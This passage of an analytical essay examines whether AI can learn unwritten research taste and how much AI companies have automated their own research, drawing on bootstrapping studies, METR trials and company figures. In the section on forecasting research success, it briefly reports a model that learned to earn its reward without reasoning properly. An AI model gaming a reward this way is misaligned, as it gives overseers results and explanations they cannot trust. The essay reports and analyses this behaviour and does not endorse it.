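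The time needed to write knowledge down is a less convincing explanation for why research taste stays unwritten. A senior researcher could write a page on when to give up on an idea in an afternoon, and good advice on that would be very valuable. But it is hard to find out where the page is wrong. PRAXIS can compare an agent's function with a correct one, and within two days the engineer with the overnight file learned what she had left out. A researcher has few chances to correct a rule about abandoning projects, and never sees how the abandoned ones would have turned out.

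## Can AI learn research judgement that nobody has put into words?

Even if a researcher can't explain when to give up on an idea, a company can record which ideas they drop and which they keep, then fit a model to those choices. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces this approach to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who suggested using simple formulas to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind".

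### Formulas that beat the expert

*Judgemental bootstrapping* means fitting a statistical model to an expert's past judgements and using the model in place of the expert. In the classic studies, an expert judged many cases, each described by the same few numerical measures. A linear regression then found the weight for each measure that best reproduced the expert's judgements, without any information about which judgements were right. The model judged cases by adding up the weighted measures.

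Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Clinicians generally believed that the pattern of scores mattered, which would make a weighted sum of the scores a poor substitute for their judgement. Goldberg correlated the judgements of the psychologists and of their models with the patients' actual diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

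| | Psychologists | Fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 judgements | 0.35 | 0.33 |

By Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 models did better than the psychologists they were fitted to, though usually by a small margin. Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula applies the psychologist's usual policy every time. The last row of the table supports him, because averaging 29 people's judgements also cancels out their random errors, and a model fitted to that average had no advantage over it.

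The *lens model equation* shows when a fitted model will beat its expert:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between their judgements and the outcomes.
- Re is how well the best possible weighted sum of the available numbers predicts the outcomes.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's judgements.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums, so it is high if the expert weighs the numbers roughly as they deserve.
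- C is the correlation between what the two sums miss. It is high if the expert knows something useful that no weighted sum of these numbers can express.

The fitted model's accuracy is G × Re. The model follows the expert's formula exactly, so Rs is 1 and the second half of the equation becomes zero.

Suppose a research director rates proposed experiments, and Re and Rs are both 0.7 while G is 0.9. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. In the equation for the director's accuracy, the first term is 0.44 and the product of the two square roots is 0.51. If C is 0.1, her accuracy is 0.44 + 0.05 = 0.49, which is lower than the model's. If C is 0.6, her accuracy is 0.44 + 0.31 = 0.75, which is higher than the model's because the model leaves out much of her valid judgement. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.37.

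For Goldberg's typical psychologist, C was only 0.08, so leaving it out made the model little less accurate. Nobody knows the figure for research taste. A director might reject an experiment because its comparison looks unfair, and a model based on cost and expected gain would miss this unless someone had thought to score fairness too.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and models of their judgements were right about 72%. But this result depended on how the data were prepared. Some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on.

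Dawes (1972) found in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that linear models with random weights could also beat real judges, so the success of these models doesn't show that they captured the experts' skill. Equal weights also worked well. In a study of graduate students, an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with teachers' later ratings. The correlation for the admissions committee's ratings was 0.19, though that figure is based on only 23 students.

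The formulas still needed a person to choose the right numbers and know whether a higher value of each was better or worse. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features they had noted in the biopsies did. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

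If AI research is similar, bootstrapping automates the easier half of judgement. A neural network can do more, because it can take in a whole log or proposal, find features itself and combine them in more complicated ways than adding them up. It could therefore learn some of the knowledge that C measures. But it has to learn what to look for from examples, and Dawes reports that even a regression may need 15 or 20 cases per input before its fitted weights predict better than equal weights.

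### Spreading the best workers' habits

Customer support provides many of those examples. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies a company that gave its support staff an AI tool. The tool followed each chat with a customer and suggested replies. Its developer had trained it on past chats, with labels showing which chats had gone well and which workers were top performers, so the top performers didn't have to explain their technique.

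The study covered 5,172 workers. Access to the tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained most. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The tool appears to have spread the top workers' practices to everyone else. Weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones, and people who had used the tool kept some of their gains when it broke down. However, the company mostly introduced the tool in stages, not at random. The tool also linked to technical documents, so some of the benefit may have come from better access to facts already written down.

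A support chat typically ends within an hour, and many customers have the same few problems. An AI company has comparable records for some research decisions but not for others. Suppose a company has 500 researchers who each make ten small decisions a day about what to try next. It could record 1.25 million of these decisions in a year of 250 working days. If each researcher also chooses two projects a year, it could record only 1,000 of those choices in the same time.

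### Recording researchers at work

Paleka points out that AI researchers do most of their work by typing, so a company could collect all of their actions and train a model to imitate them. Few public reports describe AI companies recording their own staff, however. The clearest case is Meta's Model Capability Initiative, announced to employees in April 2026. According to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, the initiative's software would log typing, clicks and mouse movements on US employees' work computers and take occasional screenshots. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wanted agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and improve.

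Meta wanted the programme to teach its models everyday computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, rather than research taste. The internal announcement described the models as already excellent at research and coding, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

The mouse-tracking programme didn't last long. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it, and Meta halted it after an engineer discovered that staff across the company could see the recordings, including private conversations. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*, reported the pause in June. The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta has not said whether it ever trained a model on the data.

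Companies also buy records of other people's work. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real files from their current and past jobs. Like a research paper, a finished file leaves out the abandoned attempts.

An AI company may be able to do better than this without logging keystrokes. Its researchers spend much of the day instructing coding agents, and the sessions record what they asked for, what the agent did and where they corrected it. The corrections are especially useful because they show where the researcher's judgement differed from the agent's.

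Even a complete recording of an engineer's work leaves out most of the reasons for her decisions. If she looks at a loss curve for three seconds and decides to do nothing, the log will show three seconds of inactivity. A model could still learn which curves she tends to leave alone if the recording includes her screen, but it could not learn from a conversation at lunch that changed her mind.

Imitation also copies an expert's consistent mistakes, although bootstrapping removes the random ones. If everyone in a company tunes new optimisers more carefully than old ones, a model trained on their work will do the same, and its judgements will look sound to colleagues who share the habit.

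Small errors can also build up over a long task. Suppose an imitator makes the wrong choice at 1% of steps in situations like those in its training data. If every step stayed familiar, it would average one mistake in 100 steps. But its first mistake may lead to a situation the expert never got into, and so never showed it how to handle. If it then gets every later step wrong, the average rises to about 37 mistakes in 100 steps.

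Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 in which the learner acts for itself and the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reaches. Those answers go into the next round of training. Bosworth's plan to learn from interventions is similar. This approach takes more of the expert's time than passive recording, but the expert only has to give the right action, not the reason for it.

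### Predicting which idea will work

A model can also learn from the results of experiments, without copying anyone's habits. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) builds a dataset from published results on standard tests in language processing. Each example consists of a research goal and descriptions of two methods, without their results. The model has to predict which method scored higher.

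They collected 11,488 pairs and kept 869 of them for testing. Random guessing would pick the winner in 50% of the test pairs. After training, a fairly small model with 8 billion adjustable numbers picked the winner in 77.1% of them. GPT-5, a much larger model without this training, did so in 61.1%.

The trained model learned to give answers without explanations, which shows that a model can acquire a useful sense of which ideas will work without learning to justify it. People often describe research taste this way. A version that Mule and colleagues trained to reason before answering scored 71.35%, but the two versions were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that explaining makes a model worse.

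Good explanations to train on were also hard to find. Mule and colleagues searched the papers for explanations of why one method had beaten another, but ended up with them for only 170 pairs. They note that researchers often work out the reason only after seeing the result. When they tried reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to earn the reward without reasoning properly, and its explanations were incomplete.

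This is promising evidence, but the task is easier than choosing a project. Both methods in each pair were good enough to publish, whereas a researcher also has to recognise ideas that will fail. Without training, the small model scored well below chance, so part of its improvement may have come from learning how to answer this kind of question.

AI companies could build a better dataset from their own records, which include failed experiments that never reached a paper. Those records would still lack results for ideas that researchers rejected without testing. A model trained on these records might learn to choose well among the ideas that researchers tested, but not whether they were right to reject the others. A company could fill part of this gap by testing a random sample of rejected ideas on small models.

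### Learning what people prefer

Where results are slow to arrive, people's opinions can take their place. A *reward model* gives each idea a score, and a common way to train one uses pairs of ideas that a person has compared. If A scores *d* points more than B, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the person's choices as well as possible.

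*TIGER* (2026) describes a system that does something similar for one researcher at a time. The researcher rates a set of candidate ideas, and the ratings train a reward model. The reward model then trains a second model to propose ideas that this researcher would rate highly. A separate program rewrites each idea in neutral language before it is scored, which should make it harder to raise the score through style alone. Another model checks each idea's quality, so the system can penalise a bad idea that suits the researcher's taste.

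This is bootstrapping with an added search step, which makes it riskier. Goldberg's models scored patients like the ones they were fitted to. A model that generates ideas searches for whatever scores highest, and some of the highest scores will go to ideas that the reward model overrates, which a better search will find more often.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a method for learning judgement from a whole research community. It uses citations to train one model to judge which papers will have more impact, then uses that judge to train a second model to propose ideas. The judge worked on papers from later years and from fields it had not trained on. It also worked when the papers being compared were matched by topic, date, authors and institutions, so it had learned more than to favour famous names. But citations measure what other researchers found useful or fashionable.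 An AI company cares more about whether an idea improves its next model, and it will not publish some of its best ideas.

### Rewarding the result

Paleka expects AI companies to try to teach taste by reinforcement learning on the whole research process. The model would propose an idea, write the code, run an experiment and receive a reward if the idea worked. It might then develop good judgement of its own instead of copying anyone's, as systems did in the cases behind Sutton's bitter lesson.

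Paleka's main worry about this plan is that useful outcomes are rare and arrive long after the idea. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) suggests starting with *speedruns*, competitions to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In one variant, competitors may change only the optimiser. An agent earns a positive reward for beating the current record, and zero or less if it fails.

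Some of these training runs take around two minutes, so one machine could in principle do 720 a day. A company that tested each idea in a six-week training run could finish fewer than nine a year on one cluster. Speedruns produce enough outcomes for an AI to learn from, but it would learn what works in small models, which may not carry over to large ones.

The reward is also sparse. If an agent breaks the record once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 get the same bad score, however close they came. A developer can give partial credit for near misses, but a single score still can't show which of a project's many decisions deserved it. An agent that chose a good idea and then introduced a bug would learn to avoid the idea. Human researchers have the same problem, but they can investigate why a project failed.

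### How good is AI's research taste now?

Measuring research taste requires a standard of good judgement, and no one has a satisfactory one. Some attempts use citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, according to the review of earlier work in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026). That paper gives a model the background to a research project and two plausible directions, then describes which kind of direction the model tends to choose, without ranking models from good to bad.

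In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas, including code generation and machine learning systems. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers judged against papers that people went on to publish in the same areas between January and August 2026.

They first checked whether agents and people built on the same earlier work by comparing citations. If an agent's proposal cites 20 papers and a human paper cites 30, with five in common, the two cite 45 different papers between them and the overlap is 5/45, or 11%. They matched each proposal with its closest human paper, and each human paper with its closest proposal. To compare ideas, they used a language model to compare summaries of the problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and rarer matches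 counted for more.

Two human papers seldom match closely either, so Zhong and colleagues measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another and called this the human level. The agents reached about 26% of this level for citations and 18% for ideas. Neither giving them more background on the field nor generating up to 17 times as many proposals closed the gap.

The agents' problems and motivations matched those in human papers far more often than their concrete approaches and plans did. This is surprising if research taste mainly means choosing a direction, since the agents seemed better at that than at deciding how to pursue it. Nanda expects people to learn in a different order, with small tactical decisions first. A model can learn a field's open problems from its papers, which usually list them, but the papers contain less information about which approach is worth three months of work.

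An agent whose proposal matches no human paper might have found something that everyone else missed, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. The experts marked the AI proposals down most for their chances of success and least for presentation.

The gap between the models and the human level probably exaggerates the models' lack of taste. Someone who published in August 2026 could read everything that had come out since January, but the agents could not. Human researchers restricted to the 2025 library would presumably fall short of the human level too, and testing them would show how far. The test also included two of the smaller, cheaper models from their makers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

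Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a test of smaller decisions. The company's staff selected 129 moments from sessions in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. At each of these moments, the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models read the session up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

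Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine percentage points, but the improvement is encouraging because both models were tested on the same moments.

The test deliberately used moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote from Anthropic. Nobody has published how common each kind of moment is, but if they were equally common and Mythos Preview won 20% of the second kind, it would win 42% overall.

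Another weakness is that Claude was grading suggestions from other Claude models, and may be biased towards their way of thinking. It also had the actual outcome of the researcher's choice, but had to predict the outcome of the model's. A stronger test would restart some of the sessions from the same point, follow both suggestions and compare the results. This would be practical for a crashed training run, but not for a choice between year-long projects.

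Anthropic still says people have the advantage in research taste, and OpenAI reports that its staff decide which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic suggests that models may learn taste as they learned to explain jokes, which they once did badly. The results on small decisions fit that view better than IdeaTaste's results on whole proposals, but neither test measured how a decision turned out.

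### Can a machine have tacit knowledge?

If these methods succeed, a model will have judgement that neither it nor its teachers can fully explain. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether that would count as tacit knowledge.

Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people respond to a whole situation rather than follow rules, and that their bodies, needs and upbringing shape what stands out to them. He therefore expected programs built from explicit rules to fail at many human skills. Neural networks weaken this argument because their developers don't write the rules. Dreyfus later accepted that networks avoided some of his objections, but doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they had something like a human body and human needs.

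In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Harry Collins argued that a machine can't fully master human language and standards unless it takes part in the life of a society. His objection therefore applies only to collective tacit knowledge, such as the standards bread-eaters share for a good loaf.

In 2014 the economist David Autor, writing about jobs, used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating tasks that people understand only tacitly, such as those that need judgement and common sense. He saw machine learning as a possible way round this difficulty, but thought it was unclear how far it would go. By 2024 he was writing that AI could learn from examples and master tasks without explicit instructions.

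Céline Budding makes the most direct case that machines can have tacit knowledge in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which requires a single internal state to cause a whole pattern of behaviour. Someone who answers 100 sums from the same grasp of addition meets this requirement, unlike someone who has memorised each answer. Budding argues that large language models can meet it too, although Davies thought neural networks could not. The definition doesn't mention a body or a community, so she and Collins could both be right.

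Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, revive an older dispute that is closer to research practice. Polanyi thought that people can recognise a good problem only if they already have a tacit sense of where its solution lies. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that a solver needs only a way to generate candidates and a way to test whether one is a solution. Recent systems for proving theorems work much as Simon described, with a neural network that proposes steps and a program that checks the finished proof. But what the network has learned about which steps are promising is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read as advice. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test has moved the tacit part of the work without removing it.

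Most of this dispute doesn't matter to an AI company, which needs good decisions whatever philosophers call them. But if Collins is right that research taste depends on a community's changing standards, a model trained on last year's decisions should gradually get worse at judging this year's proposals. A company could test this by leaving one model unchanged and comparing its choices with those of senior researchers every month. If the model agreed with them less over time, and training on recent decisions restored the agreement, the company would still need researchers to make those decisions.

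## How much of their own research have AI companies automated so far?

OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its AI agents were completing, without human help, about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI R&D. People at both companies still set the direction of research. The companies count different things, such as lines of code or hours of running time, and any of these counts can grow enormously while research speeds up only a little.

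### Agents at work in OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure means 24.8 hours of running time, often from several agents at once, rather than three days of finished research. An agent that spends eight hours on a repair that cannot work still adds a full workday to the total.

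By October, each OpenAI researcher's agents were running for 5.7 workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers work five days a week, their agents ran for about eight workdays for every day they worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's computing use rose from over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

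OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Counting tokens, as OpenAI did, may understate planning, because a program can take thousands of tokens to write while a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence.

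OpenAI uses an AI classifier to read the agents' sessions and judge whether each task succeeded. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and groups the rest by how long they would have taken a person. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In a November update, OpenAI reported that the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

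Part of this rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. In an extreme case, if an agent completes 23 of 100 tasks and a researcher then stops delegating 50 of the tasks it failed, its success rate rises from 23% to 46% although the agent is no better. Changes in delegation could also make the rise understate the agents' improvement, since OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than they used to.

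Success rates also varied greatly with the kind of work. Some of these rates come from OpenAI's summary and the others from a Russian-language report on that summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Agents succeeded on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
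| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

The first figure is surprising because reading a loss curve is an automatic skill, the kind that experts describe badly. But if most runs go smoothly, an agent that always reported no problems would usually be right. A company deciding whether to let the agent monitor runs overnight in place of engineers would need to know how many of the failing runs it caught.

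OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae reports that those who worked on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) credited people with every idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

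These accounts may be unreliable, because people may not know where an idea came from, as Nisbett and Wilson found in the stocking experiment, and have some reason to credit themselves. But they are consistent with the low share of planning in the agents' output. Some researchers also said that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to review closely before scaling it up.

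### Code and leadership at Anthropic

In a June 2026 paper, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared programs) in May. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. VibeCodeHQ reports, citing the same paper, that by the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as engineers had between 2021 and 2025.

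The 80% figure measures how much of the code Claude wrote, but not who decided what the code should do. Anthropic counts the code the same way whether an engineer tells Claude exactly how to repair a function or pastes in a complaint and lets Claude find the cause. FORTRAN would also have scored well on this measure, because its compiler produced machine code that programmers had previously written by hand.

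Anthropic's September figure comes closer to measuring who directs the research. The company estimated that the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends on how Claude rates its own contribution. It can also be hard to tell who leads a project when a person proposes the question, an agent plans and runs the experiments, and the person then decides whether to believe the results.

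Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 50 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is the kind of task that suited FORTRAN's compiler. A 50-fold gain also requires starting code with a lot of room for improvement, so it doesn't mean Anthropic could train its next large model 50 times as fast.

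*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, along with 53 interviews. Staff said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive, but more than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They tended to delegate tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check. They kept strategic thinking and design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation.

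That was more than a year and several models ago, and people now delegate much more. Still, the staff decided what to delegate largely by what they could check. That fits the history of compilers and spreadsheets better than a division between work they could describe and work they couldn't.

### One researcher automates his own tuning

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran a small public experiment that shows in more detail than any company's totals how this automation works. He had written nanochat, a compact program for training a chat model, and tuned it by hand. He then released *autoresearch*, in which an agent does the tuning.

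The agent reads a short instruction file written by a person and edits one file of training code. It trains a small model for five minutes, then measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else.

Karpathy left it running for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which also improved a larger model with 24 layers instead of 12. Together, they cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

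Several of the agent's changes corrected Karpathy's oversights. He had left out a scaling factor in the model's *attention*, the mechanism that picks out which earlier words are relevant, so it was spread over too many words. Part of the model benefited from regularisation, which discourages a model from relying on extreme values, but he had not applied it there. He had also forgotten to tune one of the settings. Karpathy had been tuning neural networks by hand for about two decades, and he did not claim that the changes were novel research.

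Karpathy used his knowledge to build a program that trains quickly, choose a meaningful score and decide which file the agent could edit. Nobody had to write down how he tunes a model, because the agent could make up for its lack of intuition with 700 attempts. If each attempt had needed a week on a large cluster, the same search would have taken over 13 years.

An insider built autoresearch, but outsiders could use it too. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, used it on his own small search model and reported a 19% better score after 37 experiments overnight. He was not a machine-learning researcher, but he knew what his search tool was for. Once autoresearch existed, other people mainly needed a task that could be scored quickly and reliably.

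### Developers who felt faster

Researchers' impressions of how much agents help them are unreliable. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

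The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developer would believe it had taken 48.

METR thought the slowdown was partly due to how well these people knew their work. AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best, which they could already do quickly. It also lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects, so they spent time correcting suggestions that a newcomer might have accepted. Inside knowledge therefore raises the standard an AI tool has to meet, but it also makes the tool easier to instruct and check.

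The slowdown is out of date. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. Both estimates probably understated the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where AI helped most. METR also suspected that the trial was missing the heaviest AI users, and concluded that the design would become less informative as developers relied more on AI.

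Companies now rely on surveys for evidence, so the gap between impression and measurement matters more. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. This comparison closely follows OpenAI's official threshold for "High" capability in self-improvement, which a model meets if it helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, relative to how they worked in 2024. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches this threshold.

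OpenAI also surveyed 101 research staff about a hypothetical trade. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to keep the best agents for three months. The answers show that researchers value agents highly, but developers in METR's 2025 trial, who overestimated how much AI sped them up, might well have answered the same way.

When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it objected to a staff survey for similar reasons, including its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The word "productive" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to speed or to the value of the work. In a 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR asked about both. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes that would otherwise have taken two days. If she would never have spent two days on it, the gain is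 only whatever the dashboard is worth to her. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise.

### Has progress itself sped up?

A company could avoid these problems by measuring whether its models improve faster than they used to. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. It then gave METR access to internal data from August to October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with about 15 staff.

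METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the current rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. It estimated that Anthropic's progress on this index had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as it would if, for example, its best model's score had been rising by 10 points a year and then began to rise by 19.

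The result depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with one model in September and 1.7 with a later one, and that the figure reached 1.9 once METR included unreleased models. Based only on released models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

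METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR explained in a July note that this requires estimating the effects of hiring more people and spending more on training, which can also improve models. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Staff told METR that agents contributed mainly by assisting people, and less by doing research on their own.

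The estimate may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's own warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks, on which models may have improved more than on messy ones, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

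Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far that automation has changed the pace of research as well as the amount of code. METR had seen the hidden data and had no stake in a high number. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

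OpenAI's comparable figure is much less dramatic. On its internal version of the same kind of index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, even though its researchers run agents around the clock. The comparison is rough at best, because the two rates cover overlapping periods and come from different versions of the index.

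### Amdahl's law

Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. But even if they were accurate, the company need not improve its models 12 times as fast. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

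1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If agents can do 80 hours of a 100-hour research project ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the whole project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. The 20 hours of work that agents can't speed up then take 71% of the researcher's time on the project, up from 20%. Even with infinitely fast agents, those 20 hours would remain, so the project could never go more than 5 times as fast. OpenAI expects the same to happen in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate becoming the bottleneck.

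Some of the remaining work isn't done by people. Suppose staff work takes half the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If agents make the staff work 12 times faster, overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. But making 70% of the work three times faster gives nearly the same result, so we can't tell from the total which description of Anthropic is right. Running 16 agents at once does little to speed up a researcher whose experiments are all waiting for the same processors. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025.

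Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but Anthropic's eightfold rise in code suggests that they don't. If engineers had spent half their time on coding, and every result needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, then even instant coding could only have doubled their output, including their output of code. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this reasoning in a July 2026 note to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become (METR, 2026). He argued that if extra code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have become at least 23 times faster to produce eight times the code. If extra code is a good substitute, for example because a researcher can test five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, coding may have sped up less.

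Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and nobody else had checked his mathematics. The example still shows that the amount of code is an ambiguous measure, because the same eightfold increase could accompany very different gains in research.

Amdahl's law may also understate the importance of research taste. If choosing what to work on takes 5% of researchers' time, automating everything else could make research up to 20 times faster before those decisions became the limit. But this calculation includes only the time the decisions take, not their quality. A bad choice of project can waste all the work that follows, however quickly the agents do it. Faster agents also finish more projects, leaving the same few people with more choices to make and more results to check.

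### Is any of this an insider advantage?

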